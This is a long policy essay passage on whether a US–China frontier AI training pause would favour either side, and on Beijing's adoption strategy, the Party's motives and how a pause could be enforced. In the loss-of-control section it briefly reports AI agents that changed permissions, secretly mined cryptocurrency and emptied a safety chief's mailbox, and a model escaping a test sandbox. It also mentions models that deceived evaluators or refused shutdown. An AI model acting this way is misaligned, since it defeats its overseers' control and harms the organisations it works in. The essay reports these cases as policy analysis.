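Neither Bessent's remark nor Johnson's deals with proposals for an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. The research limits would prevent some of the progress in methods that a follower might otherwise make during a halt. The AI Futures Project's plan also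 calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

The objection is also weaker against some domestic rules than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds that requirements such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure cost very little compared with a training run. That answers Johnson's complaint about regulation in general, but a pause is designed to slow development and would cost much more.

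A more basic reply disputes that racing protects security at all. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety oversight in order to win. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the belief depends on three assumptions:

- **A lead lasts.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
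- **Rules slow innovation.** He thinks that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did for makers of electric cars.
- **Winning makes a country safer.** He expects an unregulated race to spread tools for disinformation and cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons, and finally to produce systems that nobody can control.

His evidence on leads predates the November chip rule and has the same weakness as the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index. This part of his case becomes much weaker if Washington can build the lead of one or two years that Anthropic describes. His point about innovation applies to regulation but barely to a halt. The claim about safety matters most for a pause, and it does not depend on the size of anyone's lead.

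The Future of Life Institute makes much the same point against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first" (AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work). It argues that racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, which Aschenbrenner himself calls an unsolved problem. Bessent would presumably reply, as he told a House committee, that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). The disagreement is then about how likely the winner is to keep control, because the less likely that is, the less coming first is worth.

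Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. He also thinks the race story survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces companies' use of this story back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind China. Like the Chinese complaints about Amodei's motives, this is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that it's false.

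### Why each side sees a gift to the other

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to an essay that Chinese commentators read as a plan to contain China. The readings differ partly because the American critics imagine a pause that China ignores, while the Chinese commentators imagine one that leaves the chip controls in place.

They also compare the pause with different futures. American opponents expect controls to widen the lead if the race continues, while Chinese opponents expect their developers to keep closing it. They can't both be right about that, and an honoured pause can't leave China both closer to the United States and further behind than it would otherwise have been. Several factual questions could show who is mistaken:

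- Would the gap grow or shrink without a pause? Tencent's president expects the training of its models to slow, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months if it lost all its overseas compute, a person familiar with the company told Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Both suggest a growing gap, which would make a pause better for China. But ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule.
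- Would China's stock of AI chips grow faster, in proportion, than America's during a halt?
- How long would Chinese developers need to reach a frozen frontier, if the terms let them try?
- How much of their progress comes from following new American models? The larger the share, the more an American halt would slow China too.
- How long could either country train in secret before the other found out?
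- Would Beijing sign, and would it insist on relief from the chip controls?
- What could a country do with a lead of six months, or of two years, once training resumed? If the answer for six months is "not much", both sides are overstating what a short pause could cost them.

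## The case that a training halt would cost China little

A lead of a few months matters less to a government that mostly wants its factories, hospitals and offices to use AI well. If that is Beijing's main goal, a pause on training alone would stop the part of AI development it needs least. Chinese companies could keep finding new uses for existing models for years without training a larger one.

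This view of Chinese strategy comes largely from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive. In his account, China is competing at once to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them, and to build them into machines. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he contrasts this with an American obsession with reaching AGI first. Chan was not discussing a pause, but if he is right about Beijing's goals, China could achieve most of them without another frontier model.

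### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus with instructions to every province and ministry. The State Council (2025) named six fields:

- **Science:** research tools, shared datasets and large models built for scientific work.
- **Industry:** design, production, farm machinery and services such as finance and logistics.
- **Consumption:** AI assistants, connected cars, phones and household robots.
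- **People's livelihoods:** teaching, help with medical diagnosis, and care for the old and disabled.
- **Governance:** public services, disaster prevention, policing and environmental monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** sharing AI with poorer countries and supporting the United Nations as the main forum for rules.

The numerical targets are for adoption. "New generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) are meant to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. People often misreport these figures. For example, The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. That would be much harder, since a country could put an assistant on nearly every phone without changing how most of its companies work.

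To get there, the State Council promised public money, government purchasing, cheaper rented compute and clearer rules on who owns data. It also ordered pilot bases, where companies can test an application before paying to install it widely, and wanted officials to tolerate some failed trials. A training-only pause would affect almost none of this. The exceptions are its calls for stronger base models and for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters can run models for customers, but they are usually built to train very large models.

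The 15th Five-Year Plan, passed by the legislature in March 2026, has the same mixture. According to The Star, it mentions AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous plan. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has one chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, one on applications and one on regulation. The planners want to "fully implement" AI Plus and "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". They promise only feasibility studies for the largest clusters and only "exploring pathways" for general AI. The firmer wording for applications is modest evidence that they are the priority.

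The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more concrete. Officials are to select 1,000 companies as examples for others to copy, and they want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use across manufacturing. China already has at least that many developers of such models, though their current models may not be good enough for deep use in factories.

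### What has been measured since

Official figures for AI adoption are high but hard to reconcile. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In the same week, an industry ministry official said that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The ministry counted companies, whereas an industry may count as penetrated once some of its companies use AI. The ministry's figure is more useful here, and it suggests that most larger manufacturers have yet to adopt AI.

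Neither figure covers government offices. The planners want large language models used there too, in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", but the State Council set no numerical target for these offices, so their progress will be hard to judge.

The Chinese public has taken up AI quickly. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up 142% in a year (Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026)). By May 2026, standalone AI apps had 499 million monthly users, with ByteDance's Doubao well ahead of Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). The average user opened them about 93 times a month for a total of 183 minutes, or about six minutes a day, so use of the same models could still grow a lot.

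China also installs about 52% of the world's new industrial robots each year, according to a report cited in Qian and Liu's *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and involve no large model, so this figure shows how readily Chinese factories adopt machines but doesn't measure how much AI they use. Humanoid robots depend more on new AI, but there are few of them. Unitree, a leading maker, built a little over 5,000 in 2025, according to Chan.

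Surveys do not clearly show that China is ahead of the United States in adopting AI. In a survey of July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. Yet Qian and Liu also report that fewer Chinese organisations had put it fully into operation, 19% against 24%, and they cite a figure of 15% for Chinese companies in 2023. A jump from 15% to 83% in about a year is hard to believe, so the surveys probably asked different companies different questions. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds the comparative surveys so contradictory that it doubts whether China has any advantage in adoption.

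Shallow adoption could either strengthen or weaken the case that China would lose little from a halt. If companies have barely begun to use the models they have, most of the gain from those models is still to come. Whether companies can get that gain without better models depends on why adoption is shallow. The Global Times blames scattered applications and high deployment costs, and a training halt would not make either worse. According to Xinhua, engineers at a pilot base for industrial software in Jinan are trying to solve problems that include a weak understanding of industrial settings. Better factory data might fix that, or it might take a better model.

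### How the cost changes with the split

Measures of adoption do not show how much richer AI will make China. Qian and Liu cite an industry forecast that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year until 2040. The forecast is not specific to China, and the top of its range is six times the bottom, but it can serve as an example.

Suppose the productivity gain from AI is 0.4% a year. After five years, with the same workforce, Chinese output would be about 2% higher than without that gain. On a GDP of 140 trillion yuan, that is 2.8 trillion yuan a year. Let e be the share of this increase that companies could get from today's models, so that 1 − e is the share that needs better ones.

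A five-year halt would not necessarily cost China all of that remainder, because without the halt Chinese developers would still be short of chips. Let q be the part of the remainder that they would have delivered anyway. By the fifth year, the halt costs China

2.8 × (1 − e) × q trillion yuan a year.

| Share of the gain available from today's models (e) | Annual cost if China would have built all the better models (q = 1) | Annual cost if it would have delivered half of that gain (q = 0.5) |
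|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 trillion yuan | 0.14 trillion yuan |
| 70% | 0.84 trillion yuan | 0.42 trillion yuan |
| 50% | 1.40 trillion yuan | 0.70 trillion yuan |
| 20% | 2.24 trillion yuan | 1.12 trillion yuan |

The total gain is the same in every row, but the cost of the halt rises eightfold from top to bottom. So someone who expects AI to greatly benefit the Chinese economy can still think a halt would cost little, as long as e is high.

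Unfortunately, e is very hard to estimate. Qian and Liu's simulation, which they built to compare China with the United States and not to study a halt, shows how easily an assumption can settle it. In one version of their model, AI's contribution to output is proportional to

(R_A / R_H)^0.35 × (1 + 0.2s)^0.35.

The first bracket measures adoption, as the capital a country allocates to AI relative to the capital people use. The second measures the quality of the technology, where s rises from 0 at the start to 1 at maturity. If a halt froze s at 0 but adoption went ahead as planned, AI would still contribute 1/1.2^0.35, or 94%, of what mature AI would.

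That result depends almost entirely on the 0.2, which means that mature AI is only 20% more efficient than early AI, so it supports a halt less strongly than it appears to. Qian and Liu chose that number after looking at reports of what generative AI could save in customer service, marketing and programming. Those reports are poor evidence about models that nobody has trained. If mature AI were ten times as efficient as early AI, the same formula would give a frozen share of 45%.

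China's losses would also depend on how long the halt lasted. In the first year or two, companies would still have plenty of unfinished work with existing models, and engineers could improve the software around them. Developers could use the chips they no longer needed for training to serve more users. After ten years, companies would have already made most of the gains possible with the frozen models, so China would lose more in each further year than in the one before.

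The average gain can also obscure a small chance of a huge one. Suppose models trained over the next five years had a one in ten chance of raising Chinese output by 20%, or 28 trillion yuan a year. That chance alone would be worth 2.8 trillion yuan in expectation, as much as the entire original forecast. At one in a thousand, it would be worth 28 billion yuan and hardly affect the decision. Anyone who takes general AI seriously will therefore think the table greatly understates what a halt could cost China.

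### Is China seeking general AI?

Some powerful people in China take AGI seriously. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian (2026) of the Oxford China Policy Lab (not the Qian who co-wrote the simulation) collects their statements and disputes the idea that China only cares about applications. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described three bets on reaching AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to learn from the physical world and improve itself until it surpasses what its training data contained. Alibaba is one of China's richest AI developers, and AI Plus depends on it and other companies.

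The government's position is harder to determine. The Chinese term in the Five-Year Plan, 通用人工智能, can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI, and Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a reasonable reading when Beijing used the term in 2017. The new plan lists general-purpose large models separately, which makes AGI the more likely meaning. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" when it translated the draft (*China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026)). In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi.

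Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Gong Ke, who wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, thinks getting practical AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand story of AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei agrees. Officials who support robots probably do so because the workforce is shrinking, not because they want machines that improve themselves.

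But officials' statements about AGI are a poor guide to what laboratories do. State-backed researchers have learned to describe AGI projects in the language of AI Plus. The Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to AI adoption. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its newly committed code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, though Qian thinks most technical readers would. American analysts who search Chinese speeches for the word AGI could miss such work.

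A halt might affect Chinese work on AGI less than American work, because many Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to come from robots that learn by acting in the world. That route is slow, and much of it is data collection. If they are right, much of their work could continue under a ban on very large training runs, although a ban on self-improving systems might disrupt it. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who also thinks robots are crucial, expects large models to remain the foundation for later work, in which case a halt would hamper work on robots too. If the American laboratories are right that AGI will come from automating software research, the halt would block an advance that China was unlikely to make first, given its shortage of chips.

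### Agents and sovereignty

A more practical objection is that AI Plus may need better models. Its targets include agents, and small errors compound over long tasks. An agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 36% of the time. If a better model got each step right 99.5% of the time, it would finish 78% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real agent can sometimes catch its own mistakes, but they show how a modest improvement in a model can make an agent reliable enough for a business such as a bank to use. If many of the most valuable uses require that kind of improvement, e is much lower than current adoption would suggest.

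A standstill would hold back Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chan finds that American models lead clearly on the long tasks that agents perform. Chinese agents would stay at their current, less reliable level, whereas a common ceiling would let them improve to the American level. Some agents are already on sale, however. In September Alibaba launched a platform that lets phones carry out complex tasks across several apps, according to the Global Times. Selling enough of those phones would help Beijing reach its 90% target even if the agents were unreliable, so progress towards the target would not necessarily mean economic gain.

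Deployment may also help developers build better models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that wide use in factories, robotics and research gives Chinese developers specialised data that could compound into an advantage. A halt would keep them from training frontier models on that data. They could still collect it and use it for smaller models, and they would have a large stock of it when training resumed. The halt would hurt them most if it were permanent.

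A government that sees AI as a core sovereign capability, as the analyst Lian Jye Su says Beijing does, will not decide about a halt by looking at GDP forecasts. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also writes that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, though she doubts that betting so heavily on it guarantees success. China's new plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country a world leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

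How much sovereignty counts against a halt depends on what Beijing means by it. If Beijing mainly wants to avoid depending on foreign AI, a mutual halt would leave it with its own models and chip industry, and companies that can run both. If it wants to decide for itself when to train the next model, any binding halt would prevent that, even if the model would have earned little. Su's remark could mean either.

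### Strategy or shortage

Beijing may have chosen to put deployment first, or Chinese companies may be adapting to a shortage of chips. Chan gives both reasons. Qian thinks the shortage encouraged theories of AGI in which chips matter less. In Qian's view, these theories then developed alongside the official focus on deployment and sincere belief.

The timing suggests that the government chose to put deployment first, rather than being forced to by the chip shortage. Chan notes that China's 2017 national AI plan already aimed to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and public services. Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China five years later, in October 2022. The shortage explains more about the companies, which can be desperate for training chips even if Beijing puts deployment first. People at Tencent and Moonshot expect delays after the November rule, which suggests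 that both companies would train more if they could.

Better evidence would come from what developers do when they get more chips. If Alibaba received a large shipment and used nearly all of it to serve customers, that would suggest it prefers deployment to training. If it started a much larger training run instead, the chip shortage had probably been holding it back. Figures on how it divided its chips before and after the shipment would help most, because a single figure could reflect how many customers it had that month.

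The February 2027 deadline for rented data centres will provide a weaker test in the other direction. Companies that lose compute will have to cut training or services. Services bring in money, so a company that cuts training first may only be trying to pay its bills. Turning customers away to protect a training run would be much stronger evidence of how much a company values training.

The state's spending is better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. According to Chan, embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. This fits a strategy of putting AI into machines. A decision to build one of the ultra-large clusters now under study, and to reserve it for training, would be evidence against such a strategy. So would large budgets for the work on brain-inspired AI and world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action) that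 an industry ministry official promised this month (TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*).

Whether Beijing puts deployment first by choice or only because it lacks chips matters less for a short halt than for a long one. If chips are what hold Chinese developers back, a halt in 2027 would forbid many training runs that they could not have carried out anyway, so China would lose little even if Beijing badly wants AGI. As Chinese factories make more chips, a halt would block more runs that developers could otherwise carry out. A government that had put deployment first only because it had to would then lose much more from the same halt.

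## The case that slowing frontier AI would serve the Communist Party

The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power as well as raise China's economic output and national rank, and a technology that makes the country richer can also make it harder to govern. On this view, the Party has its own reasons to want slower frontier AI, whatever Washington does. Better models could loosen its hold on information, make a few companies too powerful, put young people out of work, and attack or escape the systems that run the country. If the Party fears these outcomes enough, some of what China gave up in a pause would be no loss to the Party.

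At the April 2025 meeting where Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, Xi Jinping said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, according to the official account. He asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems, but he also dwelt on self-reliance, chips and applications, so the session is evidence for both sides. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that AI safety has since risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it.

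### Control over information

Chatbots are harder to censor than articles, which can be deleted once, because they write a new answer every time and nobody can read all the answers in advance. A more capable model may give more persuasive answers, and users may find more ways to get around its filters. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that unchecked misuse of AI could endanger political security and ideological stability, according to Vesti.bg.

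The Party has already acted on this fear. Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents in response. The December 2025 draft would have made providers warn users against overuse, intervene when users showed signs of addiction, and block output that endangered national security. A chatbot that someone confides in every evening can influence what they believe, which gives the Party a reason to regulate it beyond protecting the user's health.

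Yet these rules govern services, and regulators can withdraw a service without stopping anyone from training a model. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, model filing, content compliance and human-like services were still among the main concerns of Chinese experts and industry when Anthropic's Mythos model was drawing attention to frontier risks. A pause would give censors more time to prepare for models that are harder to filter, but it would not help them with the models people already use.

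### Companies that become too powerful

If banks, hospitals and ministries all came to rely on one company's model, that company would have a lot of leverage over the state. The Party has shown that it will accept economic losses to prevent private companies from becoming too independent. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. The next April, regulators fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and that summer they acted against the ride-hailing company Didi and private tutoring companies. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars.

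This crackdown is the best precedent for the Party accepting a large economic loss, but an imperfect one. The regulators were disciplining companies and never told them to stop developing technology. Beijing also began to relent in 2022, when growth was weak, and it now needs Alibaba for AI Plus. So the precedent shows that the Party would accept heavy losses for a year or two, but a decade-long pause would require much more.

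A training halt would also probably do little to curb corporate power. Alibaba would keep its customers, data and existing models, and newcomers would find it harder to overtake established companies by training better models. If the Party wanted to weaken Alibaba, it could reuse the regulatory tools it used in 2020.

### Jobs for the young

Official unemployment among Chinese people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a method that excluded students. The government probably worries about youth unemployment, since it hid the figure, and AI threatens the junior office jobs that many graduates hope to get. The second version of China's AI safety framework, in 2025, added employment to its list of risks, according to a legal scholar cited by OhmyNews.

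However, existing models can also replace workers, and AI Plus encourages companies to use them. If companies could get 70% of AI's productivity gain from today's models, as in the earlier example, they could probably make a large share of the job cuts too. A pause on training would delay only the cuts that require better models. If the Party mainly feared unemployment, it could protect more jobs by slowing deployment, but so far it is promoting deployment. It may expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, or it may fear slow growth more than unemployment.

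### Cyberattack and loss of control

The Party's clearest reason to want a pause is the danger from foreign models. In his September essay, Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese regulators can't inspect those models or order their makers to stop.

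They worry about Chinese systems too. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a report on July's AI conference in Shanghai, describes agents that changed system permissions at night, secretly used company servers to mine cryptocurrency, or emptied a safety chief's mailbox. The Standard reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox (a sealed test environment) during testing. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of sandboxes and attack real systems.

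In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and wanted users to keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI thinks would be the world's first.

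China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. The committee worked on it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework says AI is tending towards recursive self-improvement and calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether its speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control", The Straits Times reports. Amodei gave much the same reason for slowing down.

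The drafters did not draw his conclusion. Their remedies are mostly engineering and management:

- Developers and users should grade risks on five levels and match their precautions to the grade.
- Every agent should have its own identity and no more permissions than its task requires.
- A person should approve any high-risk operation.
- When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running.

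OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to dismissal. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, but it still proposes testing grounds where companies that meet set conditions are exempt from liability. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies behind the framework, said these arrangements leave room for innovators to make and correct mistakes.

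The framework is not a law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the previous version useful mainly as a sign of how Chinese policy specialists saw AI risks and as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. The passage on self-improvement is good evidence that specialists close to the regulator take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the Politburo would give up growth to avoid it.

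Other official specialists seem less worried. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If the leadership shares the think tank's priorities, Beijing would be more willing to discuss limits on cyber capabilities than a general halt.

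Because much of the danger comes from abroad, this motive for a pause is much stronger if the United States pauses too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new models carry a 4% risk of a disaster in China over five years, and that American models account for three points of it and Chinese models for one. If China stopped alone, it would still face a 3% risk. If both countries stopped, China would avoid the full 4%, a reduction four times as large for the same sacrifice.

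The same fear could instead lead Beijing to keep developing frontier AI. A security minister worried about Mythos might want a Chinese model that can find the same weaknesses first, and a defender can read Chen's request for stronger AI security as a reason to build one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

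### Why the Party might press on

The Party does not have to win elections, so it relies heavily on rising living standards to justify its rule. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that the Party's leaders have signalled concern about AI safety while prioritising innovation that stimulates growth. A pause might help the Party survive if it prevented mass unemployment, but would weaken the Party if it only made China poorer.

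AI also helps the Party govern. Officials can use it to watch streets, sort complaints and search for dissent, and AI Plus explicitly includes policing. Much of this works with existing models, so it gives the Party little reason to refuse a training-only pause. The Party would have a stronger reason to refuse any agreement that restricted deployment or let foreign inspectors see how the police use AI.

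The Party also fears depending on a foreign power. According to OhmyNews, the new framework lists supply chains cut by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. By that definition, the American chip controls are an AI safety problem. Even if the Chinese negotiators sincerely cared about safety, a pause that left the controls in place would reduce one risk on Beijing's list but not this one.

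Beijing has not limited AI training, and that is stronger evidence of what it wants than any of these motives. If the Party wanted slower frontier AI whatever Washington did, it could tell Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to train smaller models without waiting for a treaty. It regulates what models may output and how agents may behave, but its published rules set no limit on how capable a model may become. Chinese developers are openly trying to catch up in self-improving AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. Either China's leaders are not yet very worried, or they are worried but unwilling to stop alone, in which case an agreement is possible.

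### Could Beijing halt development by decree?

People who expect China to slow down when it suits the Party often assume that a one-party state only has to give the order. The campaign of 2020 and 2021 lends this some support. Frontier training also happens at a few companies with large data centres, which should be easier to supervise than millions of small businesses.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, shows what slowing frontier AI would require. It begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Governments would ban systems that can escape their environment and AI that improves other AI, and would license any model above a certain size. A regulator in each country, with considerable independence from politicians, would enforce the rules and could shut down projects, prosecute people and break up companies.

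A red-team analysis looked for ways the treaty could fail and found that it makes unrealistic assumptions about states like China. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and industry. If any of these wanted a training run to continue, a regulator might overlook a small omission in a company's report, then a weak test result, and eventually a forbidden model.

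Local officials have their own reasons not to enforce a pause. Their careers have depended on growth and investment, and an AI company or a cluster of data centres brings both. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. Anhui has a similar interest in protecting iFlytek, its local AI champion, and Guizhou in protecting its cloud-computing centres.

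Companies could also evade the rules. A developer might train several models just below the licensing limit, on separate and partly unregistered chips, and combine them later. Few people at the company would be in a position to object. Internal controls at Pinduoduo, the shopping company, did not stop it from releasing apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data.

Beijing cannot fully see what developers are doing. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the CAC, told 央广网 that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Translators at Georgetown's CSET doubt that anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the Standardization Administration of China's generative AI standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), because competition is fierce and developers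 replace their models quickly.

These are good reasons to distrust a treaty that relies on an independent Chinese regulator, but weaker reasons to think that Beijing could not stop large training runs if it badly wanted to. In the pollution case, the central government got its way, though only after years of false reports, and a halt would involve far fewer sites than the smog campaign did. The greater danger is that the Party changes its mind. China now depends on foreign suppliers for many of its advanced chips and has reason to stay on good terms with them. Once it can make enough of its own, it would have less to lose by leaving a treaty, and the regulator would go along with the Party's decision.

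The red-team analysis recommends relying less on independence and more on competence and outside checks, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that report to Party-led ministries. It also suggests having Party committees inside companies watch for violations. That would help catch companies that hide violations from the Party, but not violations the Party itself wants.

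In the online discussion *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, the original poster asks whether a sufficiently desperate Party could delay the race for years by seizing Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. One commenter argues that if China's leaders became convinced that AI would probably kill everyone, they could destroy rival data centres with missiles, and China's manufacturing strength would let it survive the war. Another answers "Definitely not", because even the United States, after spending trillions of dollars, could not keep the Taliban out of power in Afghanistan.

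The comparison with Afghanistan is weak, because destroying a data centre is much easier than governing a country. But an intercontinental missile attack on the United States would invite nuclear retaliation, which manufacturing strength cannot stop. Seizing Taiwan could slow American developers, but it would mean a war and the loss of China's own supply of foreign chips. The Party's first concern is survival, so it would have to be nearly certain of disaster before either course made sense. Its own experts rank loss of control low, which suggests that it is nowhere near that certain.

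### Control at home and limits from abroad

The Party gains power by regulating Chinese companies but would give some up by accepting an international limit. According to Vesti.bg, the leadership treats domestic security and the international race as entirely separate matters, imposing strict rules at home while remaining unwilling to accept outside restrictions on development. The Foreign Ministry criticized Amodei's proposal on the same day the new framework appeared, and the two actions are consistent if Beijing wants to write the rules itself.

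The framework's annex on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. China has not proposed the independent monitors that Amodei wants inside AI companies. Its system uses company self-assessment, outside testing and official spot checks. Chinese testers could use much of this system to check compliance with a pause, but the United States would probably not accept their findings.

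The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, illustrates how Beijing combines engagement abroad with freedom at home. Its leaders present it as the Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and, unlike those institutes, did not seem set up to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing bodies, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Some members test models, including checking whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

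The people involved appear sincere. They include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to AI Safety in China, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mostly because it wants a place in global discussions. Even so, the association gives worried experts a channel to the leadership and gives foreign governments somebody to talk to about a pause.

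Whether those talks could lead to binding limits depends partly on who would inspect whom. China already admits international inspectors to selected civilian nuclear sites, so it does not reject outside inspection in principle. But it kept its nuclear weapons when it accepted those inspections, and a nuclear power station is easy to tell apart from a warhead. It is much harder to tell what a data centre is used for, and the Party would have to let foreigners close to the ones its police use.

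## How the terms of a pause decide whom it binds

People who disagree about whether a pause would freeze China in second place or let it catch up can both be right, because they often have different agreements in mind. A standstill would freeze the ranking. China could catch up only under a common ceiling set above its developers' current level. The outcome also depends on whether the agreement restricts research into better training methods or limits chip production.

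### Standstill and common ceiling

Imagine a single scale of capability on which the leader's best model stands at A and the follower's at B, with A higher. Under a standstill, neither may train a model better than its own best, so the gap stays at A − B for as long as the agreement holds. Under a common ceiling, nobody may train a model better than some level L. What the follower can gain depends on where the negotiators put L:

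- **At A or higher:** the follower may climb all the way to the leader's level, and the gap can close.
- **Between B and A:** the leader keeps its best model but can't train another as good. The follower may climb to L, so the gap can shrink to A − L but no further.
- **At B or lower:** neither may train anything better than it already has. Both keep their existing models, and the gap stays at A − B.

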